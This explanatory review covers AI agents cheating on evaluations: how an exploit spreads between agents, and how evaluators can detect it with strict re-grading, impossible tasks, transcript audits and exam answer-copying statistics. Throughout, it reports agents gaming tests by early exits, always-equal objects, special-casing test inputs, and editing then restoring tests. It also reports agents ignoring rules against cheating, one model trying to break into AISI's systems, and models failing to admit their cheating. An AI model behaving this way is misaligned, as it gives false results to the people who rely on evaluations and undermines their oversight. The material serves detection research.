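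The exploit changed as it passed from one agent to the next. Later agents placed the exit command inside otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it, and these comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Qwen3-235B cheated 16% of the time when given ten examples from Gemma itself, and 87% of the time when given ten from the end of a Gemini chain.

A theorem in the paper gives the conditions for growth. Let x be the share of cheats among one agent's passing submissions, and let the next agent see k of those submissions, drawn independently at random with replacement. Let θ₁ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among its k examples, and u₀ the chance that it passes when it has seen none. Suppose also that agents never cheat without an example and that their response to a given number of cheats stays the same along the chain. Then

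next share of cheats = Rx + terms of order x², where R = kθ₁ / u₀

Hu and colleagues call R the propagation factor. A small enough share of cheats shrinks from agent to agent if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1.

Suppose that k = 5, θ₁ = 0.1, u₀ = 0.25, and 1% of the shared submissions are cheats. In 1,000 attempts, about 50 agents will see one cheat among their five examples, and 5 of these will cheat. About 250 attempts will pass without cheating. Cheats then make up 5 of 255 passing submissions, or about 2%, which is double the original share and matches R = 2. If the tasks are easier and u₀ is 0.8, there are still 5 cheats but about 800 other passing submissions, so the share of cheats falls from 1% to 0.6%, although the agents are just as likely to copy.

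According to the formula, cheats spread best where honest work rarely passes. On an impossible task, every passing submission an agent can learn from is a cheat, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires u₀ to be above zero. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) treat misbehaviour as an epidemic and arrive at a similar threshold by multiplying the number of handoffs by the chance that a recipient goes along.

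Hu and colleagues checked the theorem against their chains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, they estimated R at 3.4 (95% interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the cheats came with justifying comments, and below 1 when they did not. They calculated that R would fall to 1 if extra genuine solutions made up about 53% of the candidate submissions. When they mixed such solutions into the shared examples, cheating persisted with a share of 36% and faded with shares of 53% and 69%. This matches the prediction, though there were only three chains in each condition.

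In the chains that grew, the comments kept getting better and the agents' responses changed with them, which violates one of the assumptions behind R. A value of R measured early in an evaluation could therefore be too low later on. R also applies only when the share of cheats is small, and a chain that starts with many cheats can grow even if R is below 1.

### Why the experiments disagree about Claude and GPT

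Vaid found that an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model he tested, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 readily adopted the exploit, but GPT-5.5 almost never did on its first attempt.

No Claude or GPT model appears in both papers, so part of the disagreement may come from comparing different versions. Claude Opus 5, for example, cheated far less than Opus 4.7 in most of Hu and colleagues' tests. The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and an approved way to give up. Hu and colleagues' targets had neither, and were told that the test program would load any extra files they wrote. A model that copied the configuration file might have thought it was part of the team's normal setup. A similar misunderstanding is hard to believe of a model that special-cases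 an input after reading a rule against it.

A third experiment helps separate these explanations. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three and gave each agent a coding task with one contradictory test. They told the agents that three earlier attempts had failed. The instructions forbade editing the test file but not special-casing. After every agent had run the tests once, a scripted fourth teammate said it had cheated, said it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent.

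Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 ever cheated, although more than 90% of these agents read the teammate's message. So Vaid's explicit rule is not the only thing that keeps recent Claude models honest on this kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time, whatever the teammate did, and never opened the message. In Vaid's experiments, where the rule did forbid special-casing, Sol did not already cheat every time, so seeing a cheat could raise its rate. Whether Sol cheats seems to depend on what the instructions allow, at least when nobody has shown it a way around them.

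Among the other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro reacted most, cheating in 78% of cases with a silent teammate, 98% after the cheater's message and 45% after the honest one. The average rates across all seven models differed less, at 63%, 66% and 56%, because several models always or never cheated, whatever the teammate did. An average can hide a strong effect in one model, so an evaluator should estimate susceptibility for the model under test, with the instructions it will actually receive.

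### A hundred agents with a shared library

In all these experiments, the researchers planted a cheat or a cheater, at least for the comparisons that isolate its effect. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead came across cheating while studying how agents collaborate on mathematics, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026). They gave 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents had a message board, private messages and a library to which the system automatically added every proof that passed. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected.

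In the first 57 minutes the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one found that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a theorem, so it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing the text. Others found its proofs in the library, worked out the method and wrote it into their own notes. Within half an hour the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

The Next Web reports that 9% of the agents dismissed the rules and cheated, and another 5% refused at first but joined in later. One of those that joined later concluded that the warning about detection was a bluff, since others had cheated without consequence. The scoring rules also gave agents a reason to join in, because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted first. Yet 62% never noticed the cheating and carried on with their proofs until no problems were left. So 14% of the agents spoiled almost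 half of the results, and the number of instances of cheating in an evaluation can be a poor measure of how many agents cheated.

The remaining 24% were whistleblowers. One audited the library and told three others that the proofs were fraudulent. Another built a test file to confirm that the exploit worked, declined to use it, posted a warning, filed a bug report and quit. Some agents organised a boycott or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. Their complaints went to a feedback address that nobody read during the run. The researchers argue that the open channels made both the cheating and this resistance possible.

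Whistleblowers make detection harder. The agent with the test file had read the exploit, written it out and run it, so a search for the exploit in agents' files would have flagged it along with the agents that cheated. Only its submissions distinguished it from them. The Claude agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment present a similar problem, because they described the teammate's cheating in about 90% of their final reports.

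The pattern of cheating recurred in independent runs, but the study had no comparison group without a library. Some of the 14 agents might have found the loophole by themselves. The notes they kept on other agents' proofs are better evidence that the cheat spread than the number of agents that used the loophole.

### The traces that spreading leaves

If a cheat spreads through contact, agents should take it up after they have seen it. Checking this requires the time of each agent's exposure and of its first attempt to cheat. It also requires the cheating rate among unexposed runs, because a high rate among exposed agents is little evidence of spread without that comparison. In Ozer and colleagues' study, 77% of Kimi K3 agents cheated in the teams with the cheating teammate, but 83% cheated when the teammate was silent. Most Kimi agents read the messages they were sent, but about two thirds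 of all the Kimi agents had written the expected answer into their code before the teammate posted anything.

Cheating should also cluster among agents that can see each other's work, as it did in Vaid's networks. The comparison has to be made within one task, because agents will cheat more on a tempting task, and if they also share a folder or a server, the cheating will seem to have spread between them even if it didn't. Part of the gap between 44% and 2% may be a difference between problems, if the 2% includes the networks on the second problem, where nobody cheated.

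A third sign is that the share of cheats rises over time. In the DeepMind run, passes rose from about 39 an hour to more than 70, even though the remaining problems should have been harder. The share can also rise without contact, because agents working alone try more desperate things the longer they fail. Evaluators could separate the two causes by starting runs at different times. Cheating that rises at the same clock time in all runs, rather than after the same running time in each, would point to contact. These experiments did not test this method. A falling share does not rule out contact either, because in many of Hu and colleagues' chains the cheat was still passing from agent to agent even as honest work reduced its share.

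Agents sometimes copy a teammate's excuse along with its cheat. In Ozer and colleagues' study, the scripted cheater claimed that everyone cheated. Of the 278 agents that cheated in its teams, 38 called cheating normal in their own words, often describing it as "the team norm", compared with 9 of 264 with a silent teammate. Such a phrase in the transcript of a supposedly isolated run would be a strong reason to look for a channel between agents, but the other 86% of cheating agents in the scripted cheater's teams gave no such excuse.

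## Establishing that a single run cheated

An evaluator needs to label every run with whether it cheated and which exploit it used before testing whether cheating rises over time or clusters among agents that share a folder. The exploit matters because two runs that cheated in unrelated ways are little evidence of contact between the agents, even if both certainly cheated.

Evaluators can label which runs cheated by regrading submissions with a stricter grader, setting tasks that no honest run can pass, or auditing the runs that passed.

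### Grading a submission twice

In strict re-grading, a second grader that known exploits do not affect grades the submission again. Hu and colleagues confirm a hack only when three conditions hold together:

confirmed hack = the code contains a known exploit, and the ordinary grader passes it, and the strict grader fails it

Their ordinary grader runs the submission inside pytest, a common testing program, where all three exploits described earlier can work. Their strict grader calls the agent's function in a separate process, without pytest, and compares the text of each returned value with the expected answer. The exploits then fail because an early exit returns no value, an object that always compares as equal still doesn't print as the right answer, and nothing loads the configuration file.

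The search for a known exploit is necessary because two graders can disagree even when the agent didn't cheat. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Nour Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) built a strict grader for two existing coding benchmarks and compared it with the original graders on 1,374 ordinary attempts. The graders disagreed on 18. In five, the tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed, which can happen without any exploit by the agent. In twelve, the agent changed or added test files, which the original grader used and the strict one ignored. Someone would have to read those twelve to decide whether the agent was cheating or just tidying up.

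Requiring a run to pass the ordinary check and fail the strict one excludes exploits that didn't work and exploits that accompany a correct solution. This rule is sensible for correcting scores but less so for finding contact between runs. A run that solved its task but also contains another run's configuration file counts as clean under this rule, even though the file could show that the two were in contact. An evaluator who suspects sharing should therefore store the result of the code search separately.

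Hu and colleagues read 400 submissions that the rule had labelled as hacks and agreed with every label. They don't report a similar check of submissions that the rule had cleared, and it does clear some cheats. Two of their models learned to hard-code the expected answers. This isn't one of the three known exploits, and it passes both graders because they use the same test inputs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests extra tests with values the agent has not seen, which works only while the values stay secret. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which describes a benchmark with a heavily fortified grader, says that no grader that works by running code can stop a program from treating particular inputs specially.

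A strict grader can also pass a cheating submission if the tests are weak. Nour Houlamy and colleagues told an agent to pass tasks without solving them, and 71 of its submissions passed the original graders. The strict grader rejected 55 of these but passed the other 16, because the tests were too loose or the answers were public. In a related trial, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. It wrote every number below ten million to the file and passed, because the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere.

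### Tasks that no honest run can pass

Impossible tasks avoid the need for a second grader, because a model can pass them only by violating the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) introduced this design as a general method. It used a language model to alter the tests in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, so that they contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected 4 might instead expect 5. In the "conflicting" version, one test expects 4 and another expects 5 for the same input. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

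Altering the tests doesn't always make a task impossible. Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct solution and an empty submission against each altered SWE-bench task, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench, so they could not check its tasks this way. Even on a valid task, an agent can occasionally pass without cheating. When they hid the tests, almost no agents passed, and most of those that did seemed to have written code flexible enough to accommodate unexpected tests.

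ImpossibleBench sorts the cheats on SWE-bench into four categories: editing the tests, redefining what "equal" means, counting calls so that the same input gives different outputs, and special-casing the test's input. On the conflicting tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each category in more than 14% of their cheats, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Two GPT-5 runs that both counted calls would therefore be a more notable match than two Claude runs that both edited a test.

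In November 2026, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench version of this design. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. Every pass was on a one-off task and used special-casing. The impossible tasks gave Ghosh near-certain labels, but because every cheat fell into the same category, the category alone could not have distinguished runs that shared a cheat from runs that didn't.

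Labels based on the final files can also be wrong about how a run cheated. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet edited the faulty test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original in its next step. Only the log of its commands shows the edit. *EPISTEME* (2026), another recent study using these tasks, separates tampering with the test file from tailoring the code to the faulty test. An evaluator who looked only at the final files would put Sonnet's edits in neither category.

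Failing an impossible task doesn't show that a run was honest. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test that staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, so a label based only on passes would have missed it. As the 2026 message boards showed, unsolvable tasks can also lead agents to turn to each other, so evaluators who add them should expect to affect the behavior they are studying.

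As in Vaid's experiments, the instructions matter. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks under Ghosh's basic instructions, on 6 when he added "This session is recorded," and on 1 when he added a sentence forbidding special-casing, so any isolated baseline has to use exactly the same wording as the runs it is compared with.

### Auditing runs that passed

On ordinary tasks, someone has to examine how the agent passed. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes one way to do this. Three AI reviewers receive the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known cheats for that benchmark. Each rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts cases with an average rating of at least 5. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search, then used human checks to narrow the criteria. People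 also confirmed each successful cheat that CAISI reported.

Audits give widely different estimates of how common cheating is. The figures below are for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string. Many of the solutions are online.

| Audit | Rate | Share of | What counted as cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman (CAISI) | 0.3% | all transcripts | cheating that produced the solution |
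| Meerkat study, April 2026 | 3.4% | passing transcripts | finding a published solution or overwriting tests |
| Dreadnode, July 2026 | 37.1% | passing transcripts | any attempt to cheat during a run that passed |

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026) reports an audit by the security company Dreadnode, which tested 22 models on 23 challenges under three sets of instructions, producing 1,518 transcripts. An AI judge read each transcript, and a program then searched it for suspicious patterns, such as a contest's name in a web search. The researchers added the pattern search because the judge had overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. When the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. With no instruction against cheating, 78 of the 210 passes involved it, and 21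 of the 22 models cheated at least once.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. The 78 cheated passes make up about 15% of the 506 runs under those instructions. That is the figure comparable to CAISI's 0.3%, and it is still about fifty times as high.

Different definitions explain some of the remaining gap. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the challenge or contest, whether or not it found the answer. CAISI counted only cheating that worked, and says that failed attempts were much more common. The Dreadnode figure therefore includes runs that might have passed honestly. Without an instruction against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, only 8 of them cleanly. With a plain instruction not to cheat, it passed 20, all cleanly. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes out of 10 to 9 out of 11. Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating had inflated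 GPT-5.4's score fivefold, but this mostly reflects the model's choice of method rather than its ability, unless the instruction only made it better at hiding its cheating. They ran each combination once and estimate that a difference of about four tasks can arise by chance. The number of clean passes rose by more than that for both models.

The models and their tools also differed. CAISI searched old transcripts, mostly from earlier models, and found successful cheating on Cybench only by o3 and GPT-5. CAISI's agents had to fetch web pages with typed commands, whereas Dreadnode's had a search tool. Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that instructions in earlier evaluations may have suppressed cheating. This can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI says its Cybench instructions did not tell models to avoid looking up solutions.

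How often GPT-5.4 attempts to cheat depends heavily on the setting. AISI found that it attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's audit, the same model attempted to cheat on 57% of challenges with no rule, 30% with the plain instruction and 9% with a severe warning. An evaluator therefore can't use a published cheating rate in place of an isolated baseline.

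Asking an agent whether it cheated is easy, but the results are mixed. In Ghosh's main study, the agents named the special case in all 55 cheating runs when he asked for a final report, although Sonnet and Opus, which produced 52 of those runs, had never mentioned it before he asked. The models in AISI's study did not reliably acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

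### Where exploit categories come from

An evaluator can only search for exploits that somebody has thought of, but automated attacks on the grader can supply a list before the test begins. Wang and colleagues' auditor, BenchJack, first maps where a grader handles material that the agent controls. It then checks the design for eight classes of flaw, such as answers left within the agent's reach or a grader that runs in the agent's own environment. Finally, it writes an exploit and refines it to maximize the score. It found 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks.

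These classes describe weaknesses in a benchmark, and one weakness can allow several exploits. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that agents could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) without seeing the grader's code, and collected 3,632 transcripts of them doing so. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Some agents cheated by installing fake software packages, some by starting a dummy process, and some by replacing the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected text. If two runs both used the dummy process, that shared method would be stronger evidence of possible contact than the fact that both cheated.

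The hacker-fixer loop uses three agents. A hacker tries to pass without solving the task, a fixer changes the grader to block the exploit, and a solver checks that a legitimate solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. On KernelBench, which tests writing fast code for graphics processors, the loop cut the success rate of previously published exploits from 62% to 0%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

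Each round produces a named exploit and a stricter grader. An evaluator could use the grader to re-grade old submissions, though this is only a proposal, and a grader that is too strict would fail honest runs. On KernelBench, for example, the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save money, and the fixer accidentally blocked a legitimate way to compile code.

How specifically each cheat is categorized also matters. If the category is "special-casing", all of Ghosh's cheating runs match, but if it is the exact text of the code, agents that copied only an idea will not match. Recording both is safer, along with details such as which test input the code singles out.

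### How labelling errors affect later comparisons

Suppose a method catches a share s of the runs that cheated and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones. If the true cheating rate is p, then

observed rate = sp + f(1 − p)

An AI judge in Ghosh's study caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, or 2.5%. If it did equally well on 1,000 runs that included 10 cheats, it would flag all 10 and about 25 honest runs, so most of the runs sent to the next stage would be honest.

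Missed cheats matter more when the evaluator compares pairs, because missing either cheat hides the match. Ghosh also tried fixed rules that searched the logs and files without an AI judge, and these caught 27 of the 55 cheats, or 49%. If the misses were independent, the rules would catch both members of a cheating pair only 24% of the time.

If an audit's error rate differs between groups, the audit can show a difference in cheating where none exists. Suppose that agents cheat in 20% of both isolated and connected runs, but the connected runs have longer transcripts. An audit that catches 90% of cheats in short transcripts and 50% in long ones would find cheating in 18% of the isolated runs and 10% of the connected ones, which would wrongly suggest that contact between agents reduces cheating.

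Errors can also cluster on particular tasks. Three of the five honest runs that Ghosh's judge flagged had adapted their code to a task whose original test was faulty. A program that counts matches would count them as three runs sharing an exploit. All 18 disagreements in Nour Houlamy and colleagues' comparison fell on eight tasks. Before treating a shared label as a sign of contact, an evaluator should check whether the task or the grader would give that label to almost any run.

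The values of s and f must come from runs whose status is known. Impossible tasks are useful because almost every pass is a cheat, but a value of s from one benchmark may not hold on another. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks and 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. An evaluator should therefore check by hand a random sample of runs from each group in the comparison, including runs labelled clean. If some labels are still unclear, the evaluator can do the later analysis twice, counting those runs once as cheats and once as honest, to see whether the conclusion changes.

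## Comparing pairs of runs with answer-copying statistics

Once every run has a label for each task, an evaluator can count how often two runs agree and compare that with how often runs without contact would agree. Exam researchers have been refining this calculation since the 1970s, and their formulas apply to AI agents almost unchanged. The hard part is estimating how often runs without contact agree, because the rest of the analysis depends on it.

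### Counting matches

Suppose that two students sit an exam with N questions. Let I_i equal 1 if they give the same answer to question i and 0 if they don't. The match count is the sum

M = I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N

Let p_i be the probability that the two students match on question i without any copying. If matches on different questions are independent, M follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which is like a binomial distribution except that the probability can differ between questions. Its mean is Σp_i and its variance is Σp_i(1 − p_i). On a three-question exam with match probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, two honest students would match on 1.6 questions on average, with a variance of 0.5.

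A copying index measures how surprising the matches between two people's answers are. The main indices differ in which matches they count and how they estimate p_i.

### Why shared wrong answers tell more

Two students who know the same fact will both give the right answer. Van der Linden and Sotaridona observe in *A statistical test for detecting answer copying on multiple-choice tests* that an answer can come from knowing, guessing or copying, and that a student who can't see anyone else's answers can only know or guess.

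Suppose a cheating student copies each answer from another student, the source, with probability one half. On an easy question where honest students match the source 80% of the time, the copier matches 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), so a match is only 1.1 times as likely from a copier as from an honest student. If honest students match on a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, the copier matches 55% of the time, so a match is 5.5 times as likely from a copier.

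An example in Zopluoglu (2019), *Computation of the Response Similarity Index M4 in R*, shows how much it matters whether shared answers are right or wrong. The M4 index counts right and wrong matches separately. On the example's eight-question test, about 53% of honest pairs would look at least as similar as a pair with five shared right answers and no shared wrong ones. Only 0.4% would look at least as similar as a pair with five shared wrong answers and no shared right ones, although the total number of matches (M) is 5 in both cases.

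The K-index, which Holland (1996) set out in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, ignores right answers altogether. Call the student who may have supplied the answers the source. Let W be the number of questions the source got wrong, w the number of these on which the suspected copier chose the same wrong option, and P the chance that an innocent student would do so on any one of them. Then

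K = Σ C(W, g) P^g (1 − P)^(W − g), summed from g = w to g = W

K is the probability of at least w matches by chance. Analysts usually estimate P from other students who got about as many questions wrong as the suspected copier. *Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics*, a guide from a testing company, gives an example in which the source has 20 wrong answers and the suspect shares 18 of them. If P is one third, K is about 1 in 4 million. But on the four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If P is 0.6, K is about 1 in 280, so 18 matches would not be unusual in a large group.

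The K-index can't detect copying if the source made no mistakes. Lewis and Thayer (1998) point this out in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, and they conclude that the index also has quite low power to detect even substantial copying when the source made many mistakes. Impossible tasks remove the first weakness, because every pass on them counts as a wrong answer.

### ω and the generalized binomial test

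James Wollack introduced the ω index in 1997. It counts all matches, right and wrong, and measures how many standard deviations the count lies above its expected value:

ω = (M − Σp_i) / √(Σp_i(1 − p_i))

Its p_i come from a nominal response model, a formula for the chance that a student of a given ability picks each option. If θ is the student's ability, the probability of choosing option v on question i is

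exp(a_iv + b_iv θ) / Σ_h exp(a_ih + b_ih θ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The intercept a_iv reflects how popular the option is in general, and the slope b_iv reflects how its popularity changes with ability. A strong student and a weak one may then both get a question wrong but tend towards different wrong options. The analyst estimates the intercepts and slopes from everyone's answers, works out the p_i for the pair, and compares ω with a normal distribution.

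The normal distribution is only an approximation here. The generalized binomial test, from van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006), *Detecting Answer Copying*, uses the exact distribution of M instead. A computer can build this distribution one question at a time:

chance of m matches after question k = p_k × (chance of m − 1 matches before it) + (1 − p_k) × (chance of m matches before it)

On the three-question exam above, this gives a 4% chance of no matches, 41% of one, 46% of two and 9% of three. The same method gives the distribution of M for a student who copied particular questions, so an examiner can calculate the test's power before using it.

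Zopluoglu's free software package *CopyDetect* computes ω, the generalized binomial test and several versions of the K-index.

### Copying in one direction or both

*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) compares two ways to calculate p_i. The symmetric version treats both students' answers as random. For each option, it multiplies the two students' probabilities of choosing it, then adds up the products, so the result is the same whichever student is the suspect. The one-directional version takes the source's answers as given and calculates how likely the suspect was to choose the same ones.

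A one-directional index can flag student A for copying from B without flagging B for copying from A, which is useful if B was unaware of the copying. A symmetric index makes more sense if the students worked out their answers together, since neither is the source. The same distinction applies to agents. A run that finds a file left by an earlier run can only have copied in one direction, whereas agents on a message board may trade exploits both ways.

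### Why a large match count is the right signal

Researchers had been flagging pairs with many matches for decades before Romero and colleagues proved that this is the best method when the p_i are known. Their argument starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which applies when there are exactly two possibilities, here guilt and innocence, and each assigns a definite probability to every result. Among all tests with the same false positive rate, the most powerful one flags the results with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under guilt divided by its probability under innocence.

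Imagine that the suspect copied only question 1. The students are then certain to match on it, and the other questions behave as before. If g(x) is the chance of x matches on the other questions, the likelihood ratio for a total of x matches is

g(x − 1) / [p₁ g(x − 1) + (1 − p₁) g(x)] = 1 / [p₁ + (1 − p₁) × g(x)/g(x − 1)]

For a Poisson-binomial distribution, g(x)/g(x − 1) always falls as x rises. The whole expression therefore rises with x, so more matches are always stronger evidence of copying. The same argument can be repeated for any larger set of copied questions. The best rule is therefore to flag the pair when M exceeds a threshold that depends only on the false positive rate the examiner will accept. This rule is best whichever questions the suspect copied, so the examiner doesn't need to know which ones they were.

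The proof only compares tests that use the total M. If the p_i differ, a test that gives more weight to matches on rare answers can do better, for the same reason that shared wrong answers are stronger evidence of copying than shared right ones. Romero and colleagues also point out that the p_i have to be estimated in practice, and that the guarantee then doesn't hold for any index.

### Error rates and power on exams

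Romero and colleagues tested the indices on 100,000 pairs of students from each of twelve national exams in Colombia. The students in each pair had sat in different rooms, so they could not have copied from each other. Every index was set to flag one honest pair in 1,000. The one-directional ω flagged between 0.52 and 1.07 pairs per 1,000 with the normal approximation, depending on the exam, and between 1.28 and 1.61 with the exact distribution. An exact calculation can still be wrong if the probabilities that go into it are estimates.

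The researchers then replaced some of one student's answers with the other's to simulate copying. Of the indices whose error rates stayed close to the intended rate, the one-directional ω with the normal approximation had the highest power at every level of copying.

Pairs from different rooms are the exam equivalent of an isolated baseline, but they can differ from same-room pairs in more than the opportunity to copy. Students in the same room often had the same teacher, so honest classmates probably give matching answers more often than honest strangers. The error rate among classmates could therefore be higher than the one Romero and colleagues measured. For agents, the isolated runs should have the same tools and budget as the runs under suspicion, as well as the same model and instructions.

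Other studies, mostly with simulated students, give a mixed picture:

- Sotaridona and Meijer (2002), in *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying*, found that the K-index kept its false positives below the intended rate, but that ω caught more copying in groups of 100 and 500.
- Wollack et al. (2001), in *Defining error rates and power for detecting answer copying*, found that testing pair after pair falsely flagged students almost three times as often as intended. With a correction for this, ω had reasonable power once a student had copied at least 30% of the questions.
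- Sunbul and Yormaz (2018), in *Effects of Test Level Discrimination and Difficulty on Answer-Copying Indices*, simulated 10,000 students. Both ω and the generalized binomial test stayed below the intended error rate, and their power depended strongly on how difficult the test was.

Screening people before comparing them seems to help. Uçar and Doğan (2026), in *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, simulated a class of 150 taking a 30-question test. They first picked out students whose results looked out of line with their ability, then compared each of these only with the neighbours in front and on either side. In one condition, ω wrongly flagged about 1.9% of students, or three in the class, without screening and practically none with it. The generalized binomial test combined with the same screening had the highest power in every condition. However, the simulated cheats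 always copied from one neighbour, which suits a method that compares only neighbours.

Detection methods are rarely tested on people known to have cheated. *Using data forensics to detect cheating in randomized computer based multiple-choice testing* describes a test in which researchers told some participants to cheat on an existing exam and compared them with honest ones. The software caught 37.5% of the cheaters, and its flags were 96.8% reliable. The researchers had tuned it on the same exam, so it might do worse on a new one.

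### From exam questions to agent tasks

No published study seems to have used the K-index, ω or the generalized binomial test to look for copying between AI agents, so this method is a proposal. Tasks replace questions, and exploit categories replace answer options. Two runs match on an impossible task if they passed it with the same kind of exploit. On an ordinary task with a definite answer, they match if they submitted the same distinctive wrong output. This second rule would suit lookup tasks like those of the agents that pooled their answers on the German wiki.

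The categories should be narrower than "special-casing" but broader than the exact code. If every run that passes a task falls into the same category, p_i is 1, and the match adds nothing to ω because the expected count rises by the same amount as M.

The isolated baseline supplies the p_i. Suppose that the isolated runs that pass a certain impossible task use six exploits, with shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The chance that two of them match is the sum of the squares:

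p_i = 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.2

The evaluator should measure these shares separately for each task. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices on the same task, so shares averaged over many tasks would make matches look rarer than they are. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) illustrates the size of the problem with two models that judge claims, with error rates of 10% and 5%. They make the same error on 0.5% of claims if their errors are independent, but on up to 5% if they are not.

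These methods also require the two runs to have many tasks in common. The agents in the July 2026 incident appear to have had one ExploitGym task each. With a single shared task and a match probability of 0.2, two independent runs would match by chance one time in five, so a match would be weak evidence of copying. The methods are better suited to evaluations in which each run works through a series of tasks.

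### Thirty impossible tasks

Suppose 1,000 runs each pass the same 30 impossible tasks, p_i is 0.2 on every task, and two of the runs use the same exploit on 15 of the tasks.

The expected number of matches is 30 × 0.2 = 6, and the variance is 30 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.8. The standard deviation is about 2.19, so

ω = (15 − 6) / 2.19 ≈ 4.1

Under the normal approximation, two uncoordinated runs would have 15 or more matches in about 2 of every 100,000 comparisons. The exact probability is about 0.00023, or 23 in 100,000, roughly ten times higher. The approximation is too low because the normal curve is symmetric, whereas the distribution of matches has a longer right tail when matches are rare. An evaluator working with rare exploits should use the exact calculation.

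A probability of 0.00023 would be strong evidence if this were the only pair under suspicion. But 1,000 runs form 499,500 pairs, and about 115 of these would have 15 or more matches by chance. Roughly one uncoordinated run in five would appear in at least one such pair.

The direction of copying matters here too, so the one-directional version is much more informative than the symmetric one when timestamps show which run came first. Suppose the earlier run had used the most common exploit, with a share of 30%, on every task. The later run would then match it on nine tasks on average, and the chance of 15 or more matches would be 1.7%. If the earlier run had used one of the rarest exploits every time, that chance would be about 4 in 100 million. The symmetric version gives 0.00023 in both cases.

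Small errors in p_i also have large effects. If the true match probability is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the number of innocent pairs with 15 or more matches rises from about 115 to about 1,370.

The calculation also assumes that matches on different tasks are independent. If the tasks instead came in ten groups of three similar ones, and each run used the same exploit throughout a group, the expected number of matches would still be 6. But the chance of at least 15 matches would rise to 3.3%, and more than 16,000 innocent pairs would reach that number. Whether real runs behave like this depends partly on how the evaluator sets them up. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's right and wrong answers tend to go together across questions. They did not when the answers were drawn independently, but they did when all the questions in one pass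 shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. An agent that works through 30 tasks in one conversation carries over much more than a seed, so its choices are probably not independent.

### Correcting for half a million comparisons

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false positive rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of flagging even one innocent pair below 5%, the evaluator flags only pairs with a probability below 0.05/499,500, or about one in ten million. In the example, this raises the threshold from 15 matches to 20.

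That greatly reduces the test's power. Suppose a run copies another run's exploit with probability one half on each task and otherwise picks one independently. It then matches the other run on 60% of tasks on average. A threshold of 15 matches catches this pair 90% of the time, but a threshold of 20 catches it only 29% of the time.

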